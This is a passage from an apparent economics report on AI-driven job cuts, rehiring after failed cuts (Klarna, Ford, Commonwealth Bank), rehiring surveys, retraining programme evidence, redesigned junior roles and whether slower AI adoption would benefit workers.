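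In another respect, the figures may understate the change. Heinze, the Texas Tech professor who counts petroleum students, found that first- and second-year enrolment reacts quickly to the job market, while students close to graduating tend to finish their degrees. If a university had four equal-sized classes and only the newest one shrank, that class would have to be 32% smaller for total enrolment to fall by 8%. The real decline is probably spread over several years of students, but the next few graduating classes could shrink by a larger percentage than total enrolment has.

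Employers who want more junior developers in 2028 will have to recruit mostly from students who chose their subject in 2024. Some could instead hire graduates in mathematics or physics, as oil companies hired engineers from other fields.

### What made the difference

These outcomes depended on whether the industry still needed experienced people later, not on how far it cut its intake. Petroleum engineers and telephone operators both went through very large cuts, but only the oil companies ran short of experienced people, because they needed them again after the oil price recovered. In radiology, demand for experienced people kept growing, so a cut would have led to a shortage, even though the forecast seemed reasonable to many experts.

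None of the four cases closely matches the main worry about AI, which is that it will do beginners' work while firms still need experienced staff. Mechanical switches replaced experienced operators as well as beginners, the oil crash reduced demand for both, and radiology programmes kept training radiologists. So these cases are better evidence for the general rule than for any estimate of the size or length of an AI-related shortage.

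These cases also show why the rule is hard to apply in advance. An oil company in 1990 couldn't know when prices would recover, and a radiology programme in 2016 couldn't know what AI would do by 2026. One response is to cut the intake without stopping it. When oil prices fell again in 2015, Chevron reduced its hiring but kept recruiting at universities. It told Reuters, in a report carried by The Maritime Executive, that it had learned from experience to keep recruitment above a certain minimum. A company that does this pays to train some people it may not need, but it avoids another missing age group if demand returns.

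## Why some firms rehire after AI job cuts

Some firms that replaced staff with AI have started hiring again within months, whereas American oil companies took about a decade to notice they had let too many engineers go. News reports use "rehiring" and "AI boomerang" for four different events. Suppose the accounting firm decides AI can do one bookkeeper's work, and later regrets it.

| Event | Who does the work afterwards | What happens to the firm-specific skill |
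|---|---|---|
| The same person returns | The dismissed bookkeeper | The firm recovers most of it |
| The firm refills the role | Somebody new | The newcomer has to learn it |
| A similar role opens elsewhere or at lower pay | A contractor, for example | The firm may never recover it |
| The firm cancels the planned cut | The bookkeeper, who never left | The firm keeps it |

The bookkeeper gets the job back in the first case and keeps it in the last, but gains nothing from the other two. These cases also don't all mean that the firm made a mistake. A firm that replaces a salaried bookkeeper with AI and a part-time contractor may be satisfied with the result.

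### How many job cuts employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps laid-off staff find work, counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). AI's share of announced cuts therefore rose from less than 5% to about 21%.

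The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, when Procter & Gamble announced a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, giving AI as one reason. Ohio, where the company is based, had more announced cuts that month than any other state, so this one plan may account for much of the increase. Most of the jobs in the plan probably still exist, and the company has several years to revise it.

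These numbers are small relative to the American economy. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits in one week in late November, the lowest figure since 1969. Even that is more than the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI in eleven months. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market research firm Lightcast, says the labour data don't show AI replacing workers on a large scale (Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)).

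Employers may blame AI for job cuts too often because it sounds better than falling sales. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports his remark and adds that companies such as Microsoft and Meta have cut staff to free up money for AI spending. AI is in a sense a cause of those cuts, even though it did not take over the work.

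A survey of 350 executives by the research and advisory firm Gartner gives another reason for doubt. The executives worked at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns on the technology were high or poor. If firms were cutting jobs mainly because AI did the work well, one would expect more cuts where returns were high. Some firms with high returns may have chosen to grow instead, but that doesn't explain why so many firms with poor returns cut jobs.

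The Challenger count can also understate the number of jobs that AI has replaced, because it includes only announced cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reduced its workforce by 22% in a year, to 3,500, mostly without layoffs. About a fifth of its employees leave every year, and it stopped replacing them, according to ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*. The count also leaves out juniors whom firms would have hired without AI. And an employer that does announce layoffs may call them "restructuring" if it fears a dispute with staff or customers about AI.

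### Three companies that changed course

#### Klarna

In February 2024, Klarna said that its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). Some later reports described this as 700 lost jobs, including one in The Independent that said AI had replaced 700 workers. But the number was Klarna's estimate of the chatbot's workload, and a few thousand of the human agents who served its customers worked for outside contractors.

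In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began hiring again with two freelance agents but kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). It planned to eventually replace its outsourced agents with freelancers working from home. So Klarna mostly opened similar jobs on different terms, and many of them were meant to replace contractors rather than the chatbot.

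Klarna's chatbot took on more work. In November 2025 the company said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). A year later Klarna was directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people and using human agents for complex or sensitive cases (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). Klarna's own figures suggest that it wasn't giving up on AI. An engineer who tested the chatbot in 2024 found that it accurately repeated the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a human. Klarna's mistake seems to have been keeping too few good people to help the customers the chatbot couldn't.

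#### Ford

Ford announced in June 2026 that it had brought in 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards", over the previous three years. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. In a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it added them "through internal promotions or new talent", which means some of the 350 had never left.

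Ford says it went wrong by relying more and more on automated quality systems. Managers assumed that an AI tool given the company's design requirements would produce a good car, but those requirements contained only the engineers' knowledge that Ford had already written down. Veteran engineers now train younger ones, reprogram the AI tools and run mandatory meetings to look for faults before a part reaches the factory.

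It is unclear whether Ford had dismissed the same engineers because of AI. Rosenholtz suggests it may have, but Ford did not mention such a cut in its statement, and experienced engineers also leave by retiring or changing employers. Ford still uses AI heavily. One of its systems checks hoses and electrical connections with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants (Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*).

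In one year Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of faults during the first three months of ownership. Ford gives its veteran engineers much of the credit. But it had also put engineering, manufacturing and quality under one manager in 2023, and the cameras may have helped too, so the ranking doesn't show how much the engineers contributed. Most recalls involve older cars, which the survey doesn't cover, and Ford still expected to spend more than $1 billion on warranty and materials costs in 2026.

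#### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank said it would cut dozens of call-centre jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to answer. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank cancelled the cut, apologised and admitted that it still needed the jobs. It let the affected staff stay, move to another role or leave, and it continued to invest in AI.

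The bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, which it could have checked against its own call volumes and overtime before announcing the cuts. The case provides little evidence about how well the bot handled calls.

### What the surveys measured

Companies don't always publicise their reversals, so case studies can't show how common they are. Four companies have published figures, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. Careerminds helps employers manage layoffs, Robert Half is a recruitment agency, SHL sells tests for assessing staff, and Gartner sells advice on workforce planning. The Careerminds results come from Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, and the Robert Half and SHL results come from Hong. Gartner's prediction comes from Tilo's *AI rebounding will cost more* (2026).

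| Company | Who answered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals, in February 2026, who had made layoffs in the past year | Of organisations that made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled a quarter to half of the roles, and 35.6% more than half |
| Robert Half | American hiring managers, in July 2026, whose organisations had cut positions because of AI | 32% had later reinstated the same or similar roles |
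| SHL | More than 2,000 American and British adults, in June and July 2026 | 16% said their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back |
| Gartner | Nobody, since this is a prediction | 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029 |

Careerminds counted roles, although news reports often present its results as numbers of rehired staff. Just over half of the HR professionals said they had rehired within six months. But 2.1% said they had waited more than a year, which should be impossible for a layoff made within the past year, so some may have been thinking of an earlier one.

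In Robert Half's survey, managers could say they had reinstated roles even if they had brought back only one position out of fifty. Of those who reported reinstating roles, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% mentioned increased demand, which may require extra staff even if AI has done everything the firm hoped for.

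SHL's figure is hard to believe as an estimate for the whole population. Among Americans it was 19.1%, which would be about 30 million of the country's roughly 160 million workers. Yet only 3.3 million Americans lost a long-held job for any reason between 2023 and 2025, and employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023. Both counts leave people out, but not tens of millions. Some respondents may have meant that AI had taken over part of their work, or that they had temporarily moved to another role.

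In September 2026, Gartner predicted that 30% of employees laid off because of AI would *need* to be rehired, often at much higher cost (Tilo, 2026, *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*). In October, it predicted that this 30% would be rehired if organisations did not overhaul their workforce planning. The first version could prove right and the second wrong, because a firm can need workers and still not rehire them.

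These figures cannot be combined into one rehiring rate because they are shares of different things. Suppose ten firms each cut 100 jobs because of AI. Four of them later refill 30 roles each, and offer 10 of those to the people who used to hold them. Then 40% of the firms have reinstated roles, but the ten firms together have refilled only 12% of the roles they cut and offered jobs back to only 4% of the workers they dismissed.

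### What it costs to reverse a cut

Suppose the accounting firm's bookkeeper costs $80,000 a year, and an AI system that might do the same work costs $10,000 a year. If it can, replacing the bookkeeper saves $70,000 a year. After paying $20,000 in severance, the firm is $190,000 better off over three years.

Now suppose the AI can't do the job, and the firm takes six months to find out. It then hires a replacement and cancels the software. The table compares the result over three years with keeping the original worker.

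| Item | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|
| Six months of savings | +$35,000 |
| Severance | −$20,000 |
| Errors, rework and lost clients | −$60,000 |
| Recruiting a replacement | −$15,000 |
| Work lost while the replacement learns the firm's clients and files | −$25,000 |
| 10% higher pay for two and a half years | −$20,000 |
| Total | −$105,000 |

The work is lost because newcomers lack firm-specific skill. In the staffing model of Friebel and colleagues, this also makes seniors hired from outside less productive at first. A returning bookkeeper would already have the skill, and the firm wouldn't have to search for candidates. It could therefore pay its former bookkeeper 30% more than before without spending more than it would on a newcomer who costs 10% more.

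In SHL's survey, 51% of former employees whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise first, and 42% wanted written guarantees about job security. These figures cover only about 320 people and don't show whether they got what they wanted. Lucy Beaumont of SHL says in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026) that others don't want to return at all.

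#### Why it can pay to wait

The firm could instead keep the bookkeeper for six months and run the AI system alongside, which costs $5,000 in software. If the AI can do the job, the firm then cuts the position and is $150,000 better off over three years, $40,000 less than if it had cut the position at once. If the AI can't do the job, the firm loses only the $5,000.

If there is a 50% chance that the AI can do the job, cutting the job at once is worth $42,500 on average and the trial is worth $72,500. Cutting at once is better only if that chance is above 71%. But a manager who compared cutting the job only with keeping it forever would cut it at any chance above 36%. Between 36% and 71%, cutting at once is profitable on average, but the trial is worth more.

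When a firm is unsure what the tool can do, it benefits from keeping staff because it can still dismiss them later, whereas undoing a dismissal is expensive. Waiting is worth less when a cut is easier to reverse. If the firm could immediately rehire the same bookkeeper at the old salary, it should cut the job as soon as the tool's chance of success is above 50%. It needs better evidence before cutting jobs that depend heavily on knowing the firm. Retraining the bookkeeper for other work would also keep that knowledge.

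The trial is useful only if it shows what would happen without the bookkeeper. A conscientious bookkeeper will correct the AI's mistakes, perhaps without telling anyone, and the firm will conclude that the AI is ready. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that companies often don't understand their own workflows well enough before they hand work to AI. In a better trial, the AI would handle a few clients alone and a senior would compare the accounts afterwards.

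The calculation also leaves out the bookkeeper, who may spend those six months without a salary. The severance equals only three months of the job's cost to the firm.

### A failed cut may succeed a year later

A failed job cut shows only what a particular AI tool could do at the time. The organisations in the Careerminds survey made their layoffs between early 2025 and early 2026, and the tools have improved a great deal since. In METR's trials, for example, software developers whom AI had slowed down seemed to work faster with newer tools within a year or so. An accounting firm that rehired its bookkeeper in 2025 should test current systems before assuming it still needs a bookkeeper.

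Better AI solves some of the problems that lead firms to rehire. It makes fewer mistakes, so it needs less checking, and it can handle some of the difficult cases that earlier chatbots passed to people. But even a very capable system will miss that a client regularly leaves out a second bank account unless somebody has recorded it or it can be inferred from the client's papers. Firms that rehire can reduce this problem by having experienced staff train the tools, as Ford's engineers are doing. That would also make a later cut more likely to succeed, and Rosenholtz remarks that Ford's veterans may be training their own replacements.

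A firm that expects better AI also has a reason not to rehire after a failed cut. In the example, the faulty AI system costs the accounting firm $50,000 a year more than the bookkeeper did, counting errors and lost clients. Hiring a replacement costs $40,000 in recruitment and lost work, plus $8,000 a year in higher pay. If a better system then takes over, the firm pays another $20,000 in severance. So if the firm expects that system within about 17 months, it will save money by keeping the faulty one. Counts of rehiring will therefore miss some failed cuts, and the firm's clients will get worse accounts until the better system arrives.

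A temporary contract without severance would make rehiring worthwhile if the better system were more than about 11 months away, but it would leave the returning bookkeeper with little protection. Holtom advises people in this position to ask for a renewable one-year contract, with a payment if the employer ends it early.

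## Retraining staff and redesigning junior jobs

The accounting firm could teach the bookkeeper to check AI's work instead of dismissing them. If it does dismiss them, a public programme could help them become a nurse. Neither option would help next year's trainees, whose first job would still lack the tasks beginners used to learn from.

Current staff, displaced workers and junior employees need different remedies. Teaching current staff to use AI should raise the firm's output, and retraining displaced workers for another occupation should raise their later earnings. Redesigned junior jobs succeed only if the people in them can work unsupervised some years later.

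Employers and governments tend to report how many people they have trained or how much they have spent, which measures effort rather than results. India's government, for example, wants sewer cleaners to operate robots instead of climbing into manholes. Its programme has registered tens of thousands of cleaners, but there is no public, verified count of how many have become robot operators (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*).

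### Teaching current staff to use AI

A lack of training probably holds back the use of AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) cites a Danish survey in which 43% of workers in exposed occupations named the need for more training as the largest barrier to adopting ChatGPT. But the survey doesn't show what training would achieve. Hyman and colleagues point out that studies inside firms generally don't separate the effect of training staff from the effect of the AI itself.

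A firm can easily overestimate how much AI training helps. Suppose ten of the thirty people at an accounting firm volunteer for an AI course and afterwards complete 25% more work than their colleagues. If they already completed 20% more before the course, the course explains little of the difference.

The firm could measure the course's effect more reliably by giving everyone the software in January and choosing at random who takes the course then and who takes it in July. Until July, any difference between the groups too large to be chance would be due to the course. The firm should count only work that passes review, since training that produces faster but worse drafts just shifts work to senior staff.

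It should also compare how many people leave. Knowing how to check AI's work is useful to other employers too, so training an accountant to do it may make it easier for a rival to hire them away. But people may also stay longer with an employer that keeps their skills up to date, and theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

### Preparing displaced workers for another occupation

The evidence on displaced workers is much better. The United States pays for retraining mainly through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Most people who use its services get only job matching, careers advice or similar help. About 5% receive training (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*).

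Hyman and colleagues compared each trainee with someone who had received only help finding a job. Both came from the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure to AI, and left the programme in the same year. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, sex, education and location.

The newest edition of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* reports that people from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter from training before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. It attributes the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills complementary to AI.

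An earlier edition, with data up to 2023, put the average gain at about $1,470 a quarter, or 14% of earnings. People who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained only $1,039, or 29% less. Moving away from AI therefore paid better than moving towards it, at least at first. The earnings records stop three quarters after people leave the programme, so they would not show an AI-related career that pays well only later.

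The most common AI-exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Few of the AI-exposed trainees were programmers or accountants. The records gave complete occupation codes for only 22% of the training periods, although people with and without codes looked similar in other respects.

The main doubt concerns who gets training. Hyman and colleagues argue that selection is partly random because a caseworker has to approve each trainee. But a good caseworker would presumably approve the people most likely to benefit, and their advantages may not appear in the records.

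#### A less hopeful reading of the same programme

Jacobs and Canedy analysed about 23 million completed periods of participation in the same programme and concluded that it rarely moves people into work that is harder to automate. Where the records were good enough to tell, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jacobs and Canedy included everyone who used the programme's staffed services, most of whom received no training. They also measured how routine a job is, not how much of it AI could do. Among people who did train, 39% moved into work with fewer routine mental tasks, compared with 22% of those who didn't. Jacobs and Canedy call this increase slight, but it is fairly large. However, people who sign up for training may be keener to change occupation anyway.

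More than three-quarters of trainees earned more after the programme than before it, but this overstates the benefit of training because earnings can recover without it. Suppose a clerk who normally earns $10,000 a quarter loses hours and earns $6,000 in the quarter before asking for help. If the clerk earns $9,000 a quarter a year later, that is a 50% rise since enrolment, even if the training did nothing. Hyman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing trainees with people who had similar earnings before the programme.

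The trainees' most common new occupation was truck driving, which 16% of them entered, compared with 5% for registered nursing. Language models can do little of a truck driver's job, but self-driving vehicles might do more of it, so retraining can move workers into jobs exposed to a different kind of automation.

Jacobs and Canedy note that earlier randomised trials of American public training found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. Either the recent gains partly reflect who gets training rather than what it does, or training became more valuable when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues favour the second explanation because the gains were largest in the years with the tightest labour markets.

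If they are right, retraining would help least when AI puts many people out of work at once. But they also cite an analysis of more than 200 programme evaluations which suggests that such programmes do more good when jobs are scarce.

### Training for a particular industry

Some training programmes have raised earnings in randomised trials. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four trials covering 6,465 people, most of them on low incomes and without a degree. The programmes choose an industry that is hiring, work with its employers, teach skills that lead to a recognised certificate, and help people find a job. In the year after training, participants earned 14% to 38% more than similar applicants who had lost the lottery for a place. Three of the trials followed people for at least five years, and the gains in the last year measured were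 still 12% to 34%.

These averages hide large differences between providers. In a trial called WorkAdvance, four organisations ran the same kind of programme for different industries. The table shows the results in the second and third years after the draw.

| Provider | Industry | Effect on yearly earnings | Increase in the share working in that industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology | +$4,877 (31%) | 42 points |
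| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care and manufacturing | +$1,532 (12%) | 18 points |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport and manufacturing | +$870 (6%) | 23 points |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Pest control and environmental clean-up | −$90 (−1%) | 11 points |

Only the Per Scholas gain is statistically significant. Per Scholas had the most experience with this type of training, but the pay in its chosen industry probably mattered at least as much. Network administrator, one of the most common jobs among its participants, paid over $60,000 a year on average. At Towards Employment, the most common job in the target industries was personal care aide, with average earnings of $13,000. St. Nick's also moved people into its chosen industry, but those jobs paid about the same as the ones they would have found elsewhere.

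The measured effect of a training programme also depends on whether people who don't get a place find training elsewhere. Three later health-care programmes had no detectable effect on earnings. Their participants received little more training than the comparison group, which had found other courses, and the jobs they trained for tended to pay poorly.

#### How long the gains last, and what they cost

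The Per Scholas earnings gains lasted a long time but may be fading. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports that participants earned 14% to 15% more than the comparison group in years seven and eight. In years nine and ten the difference was 5% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, helped pay for these follow-ups. Over the ten years, participants earned about $42,000 more, and the programme costs about $8,000 per person. MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial, found no significant effect on average earnings in 2017 and 2018 at the other three WorkAdvance providers.

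Year Up, a programme for people aged 18 to 24, has the best long-term results. Participants train in information technology or finance for six months, then do a six-month internship. In the seventh year they earned $8,251, or 30%, more than the comparison group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026). They were no more likely to have a job, so the gain came from better-paid work.

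Year Up costs about $28,290 per person. A cheaper version had no effect on earnings three years after people joined. The public programme spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for roughly 200,000 people, or $2,500 each, and this lower spending per person may be one reason for its weaker record in trials.

Employers pay 59% of Year Up's cost, or $16,700 per intern, in return for the interns' work. They may not want to pay that much once software can do most of this work.

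The jobs may also have changed since the WorkAdvance trial, which enrolled people between 2011 and 2013. Per Scholas trained its participants for work such as staffing a help desk. AI can now do much of that work, so the same course might not benefit trainees today. But Per Scholas has adapted before, moving from computer repair to a wider range of technical skills between its two trials.

Whether these programmes work is disputed. A federal review of the evidence rated most of the results for Year Up and Project Quest, a health-care programme in Texas, as zero or negative. According to a Brookings essay, the review used some arbitrary rules and left out several newer reports with better long-term results.

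#### Who gets in

The successful programmes choose their applicants carefully. WorkAdvance providers required applicants to have reading and mathematics skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or higher, and could require a drug test. Applicants also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which put off the less motivated. Per Scholas turns away people who are unlikely to finish and people qualified enough to find a job easily without it.

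The trials assigned places by lottery after this screening, so they show that training helped the people who passed but not whether it would help the rest. Suppose a programme accepts 20 of 100 applicants and raises their earnings by $5,000 a year. If it took all 100 and the other 80 gained nothing, the average gain would fall to $1,000, and the cost per person helped would be five times as high.

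A 55-year-old accountant who loses a job to AI has more education than most people in these trials but less time to recover the cost of retraining. Jacobs and Canedy found that success in the public programme declines with age. Many workers exposed to AI may not need much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs have above-average means of coping with a change of job. Public money would probably do more for the other 10.8 million.

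Even good training can only change who gets the job. If there are 1,000 vacancies for network technicians and a programme trains 1,000 people to fill them, other applicants lose out. A French experiment found this effect for job-search help, but only where unemployment was high. Katz and colleagues expect a smaller effect from programmes that teach skills employers are short of. Their expectation is reasonable for a few thousand trainees, but less so if AI displaces a whole occupation and everyone in it retrains for the same job.

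Apprenticeships had the highest success rate in the public programme, but employers choose their apprentices, so the high rate may reflect good selection. Apprenticeships make up only about 2% of the programme's training, and their number depends on how many beginners employers are willing to take.

### What a redesigned junior job contains

In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so the company had to rewrite them (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). The new jobs involve more judgement, customer contact and supervision of automated systems (Salivio, *IBM to triple US entry-level hiring amid AI shift*, 2026).

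PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* reports that IBM would not give any hiring figures. Without a starting number, outsiders can't tell how many people IBM plans to hire or check whether it tripled entry-level hiring.

LaMoreaux told a conference that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring" now (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This fits the delay model, provided that rivals don't hire the new staff away. The number of 2026 hires doing senior work in 2031, and the number doing it at IBM, would measure the plan better than the number hired.

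In a redesigned first year at the accounting firm, a junior might prepare a small client's accounts without AI once a week, compare them with the AI's version, and explain the differences to a senior. The junior would also review AI drafts for other clients, and a senior would check a sample of those reviews. In the first month, the junior would join client meetings, and soon after would start phoning clients about odd entries. Every six months they would move between bookkeeping, tax and audit to see how a mistake in one causes problems in another.

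The learning experiments described earlier support having juniors try a problem before they see the answer. Client contact also gives the firm a commercial reason to keep the junior job, because managers are less willing to give work that depends on judgement and context to AI. The case for rotation is weaker, since a junior is least useful just after each move.

If a set of accounts takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, a junior who does one set a week by hand spends about 200 extra hours a year on it. At $30 an hour, that costs $6,000, and a weekly hour with a senior at $100 an hour adds another $5,000. Redesigning the job therefore restores the training bargain only if the junior's other work becomes worth at least $11,000 a year more than before.

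Employers can avoid that cost by requiring more skills and experience from applicants instead of training them. Rost and Stephany use the word "seniorisation" for junior jobs that take on work experienced people used to do. In the software vacancies that Westby and colleagues studied, the remaining junior jobs required more communication skills as well as more experience. Seniorisation could be good for beginners if the firm teaches them to do the harder work. But if the firm expects them to arrive with two years' experience, it only shifts the cost of training to another employer.

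#### A career ladder for India's call centres

Call centres show how difficult it is to replace entry-level jobs. In India, they have long hired many graduates to reset passwords and check orders, work that voice AI can now do. Ravindran and colleagues suggest that beginners could instead start by supervising and correcting the AI. They might then become escalation specialists, who take the calls AI can't resolve, then quality evaluators, designers of AI conversations and finally operations supervisors.

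Ravindran and colleagues present this as an illustration and leave open whether firms will pay for it. Their cost figures suggest that firms will be strongly tempted not to. A human agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, and a managed voice AI service costs 4 to 9. They describe the difference as four- to fivefold, but the midpoints of those ranges differ by a factor of about two.

The career ladder would also have fewer jobs. Suppose a call centre with 100 agents gives AI 80% of its calls, and the remaining calls take twice as long. It then needs 40 agents. Even if it adds ten evaluators and designers, it has half as many jobs as before.

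The work left for people may be poorly suited to beginners. Call-center agents used to learn on easy calls before moving on to hard ones, but newcomers who get only the calls the AI couldn't handle have no easy ones to learn on. Ravindran and colleagues list stress and burnout in such jobs among the effects researchers should track.

### Can reviewing AI's work teach judgement?

Most redesigned junior jobs rest on the assumption that people can learn to judge work they have never done themselves. This has some merit, because a junior who reviews 20 sets of accounts a week sees about 1,000 a year, far more than they could prepare by hand, and recognising a suspicious stock figure depends partly on having seen many ordinary ones.

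Juniors who check accounts prepared by AI have fewer mistakes to learn from as the AI improves. If 2% of accounts contain a serious error, a junior who checks 1,000 sets a year will see 20 errors. If they notice half and nobody points out the rest, they learn from ten. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, they will see only two a year, and will probably have stopped looking carefully. Finished accounts also don't show the choices behind them, so a junior who has never had to decide whether a payment was a repair or an investment may not realise there was a decision to make.

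An accountant may wait years to learn that a judgement was wrong, while customer-support agents see within seconds whether a reply worked. A firm can fix part of this problem by planting errors from old cases in, say, one file in ten, which would give a junior accountant 100 such files a year. The junior should record a verdict on each file before learning the answer.

The experiments described earlier don't answer the question, because the programmers in them could already program and the support agents also wrote replies themselves. A fairly simple direct test would randomly assign half of a group of new trainees to prepare accounts by hand for part of their first year, while the other half only reviewed AI's drafts. Two years later, both groups would look for errors in the same unfamiliar accounts without AI. With twenty juniors at one firm, the test could detect only a very large difference,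 so a professional body would have to run it across many firms.

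## Whether slower adoption would be better

The accounting firm may go slowly for its own benefit, for example by testing an AI system for six months before it dismisses the bookkeeper. Whether society would gain if firms adopted AI more slowly than suits them is a separate question. The case for slowing them down depends on three claims: skilled workers who lose their jobs suffer large and lasting losses, firms ignore part of the cost of automating, and delay costs less than it saves.

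### How much displaced workers lose

The best-known estimate of the earnings displaced workers lose comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving employees who left struggling firms earned about 25% less per year in the long run than if they had kept their jobs. At that rate, an accountant on $80,000 would lose $20,000 a year.

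The working-paper version, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), describes the method. The economists had quarterly earnings records for 5% of the state's employees from 1974 to 1986, and studied people who had spent at least six years with one employer. They counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had shrunk by more than 30% from its peak in the late 1970s. They compared those who left with those who stayed, allowing for how fast each person's pay had been growing beforehand. Without that adjustment, the estimate might only reflect firms letting their weaker employees go first.

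Workers' pay began to fall behind before they left, and those who found work in similar firms still lost a lot, so leaving a declining industry can't fully explain their losses. Their old jobs must have paid a premium that the next employer didn't match, perhaps for firm-specific skills or because a union had negotiated higher wages.

The 25% estimate may be too high for layoffs in a healthy economy, because unemployment in western Pennsylvania was above 10% at the time. It may also be too low, because the sample leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without earnings. We can infer little from it about juniors laid off after one year, who have hardly any firm-specific skill.

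Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. That is a share of the lost earnings, not of the layoffs, which may have had other causes. For example, a bookkeeper whose employer went bankrupt might find that other firms now want software skills the bookkeeper doesn't have, and settle for lower-paid work in another occupation.

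Braxton and Taska tracked how the computer and software skills in job advertisements changed between 2007 and 2017. According to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, people from the occupations where these requirements grew fastest lost the most, mainly because they switched occupations. AI could have the opposite effect in some jobs, since it lets people operate complicated software by describing what they want. Slower adoption would reduce the loss only if people used the extra time to learn the skills employers were starting to ask for.

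#### Has AI raised unemployment?

So far the effect on unemployment looks small. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) estimates that language models have raised America's natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump, by about 0.2 percentage points. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly 340,000 people.

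Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board estimated the long-run trends in how often people lose jobs and how often unemployed people find them. If 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 1.5 / (1.5 + 30), or 4.8%. If only 28.7% find one, it settles at 5.0%, even though layoffs haven't risen. Something like this seems to have happened since language models arrived. People in occupations and industries where AI matters most have had more trouble finding work than others, but they have not become noticeably more likely to lose their jobs.

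The two economists stress that the estimate is very uncertain. A separate calculation, based on how unequal people's chances of finding a job have become, gives 0.1 to 0.15 points. The economists also see recent signs that hiring of the most affected workers is recovering.

The claim about large losses is therefore true of long-serving employees who lose their jobs, but AI has not yet displaced many of them. Its clearest costs may fall on people firms never hired, and the Pennsylvania study doesn't measure their losses.

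### Costs that firms leave out

A large loss is a reason to slow firms down only if they ignore part of it when deciding how fast to adopt AI. Workers' lost pay and undertraining are both externalities that firms ignore in this way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) adds a loss that falls on other firms. Workers are also customers, so when a firm dismisses them, its rivals lose sales too.

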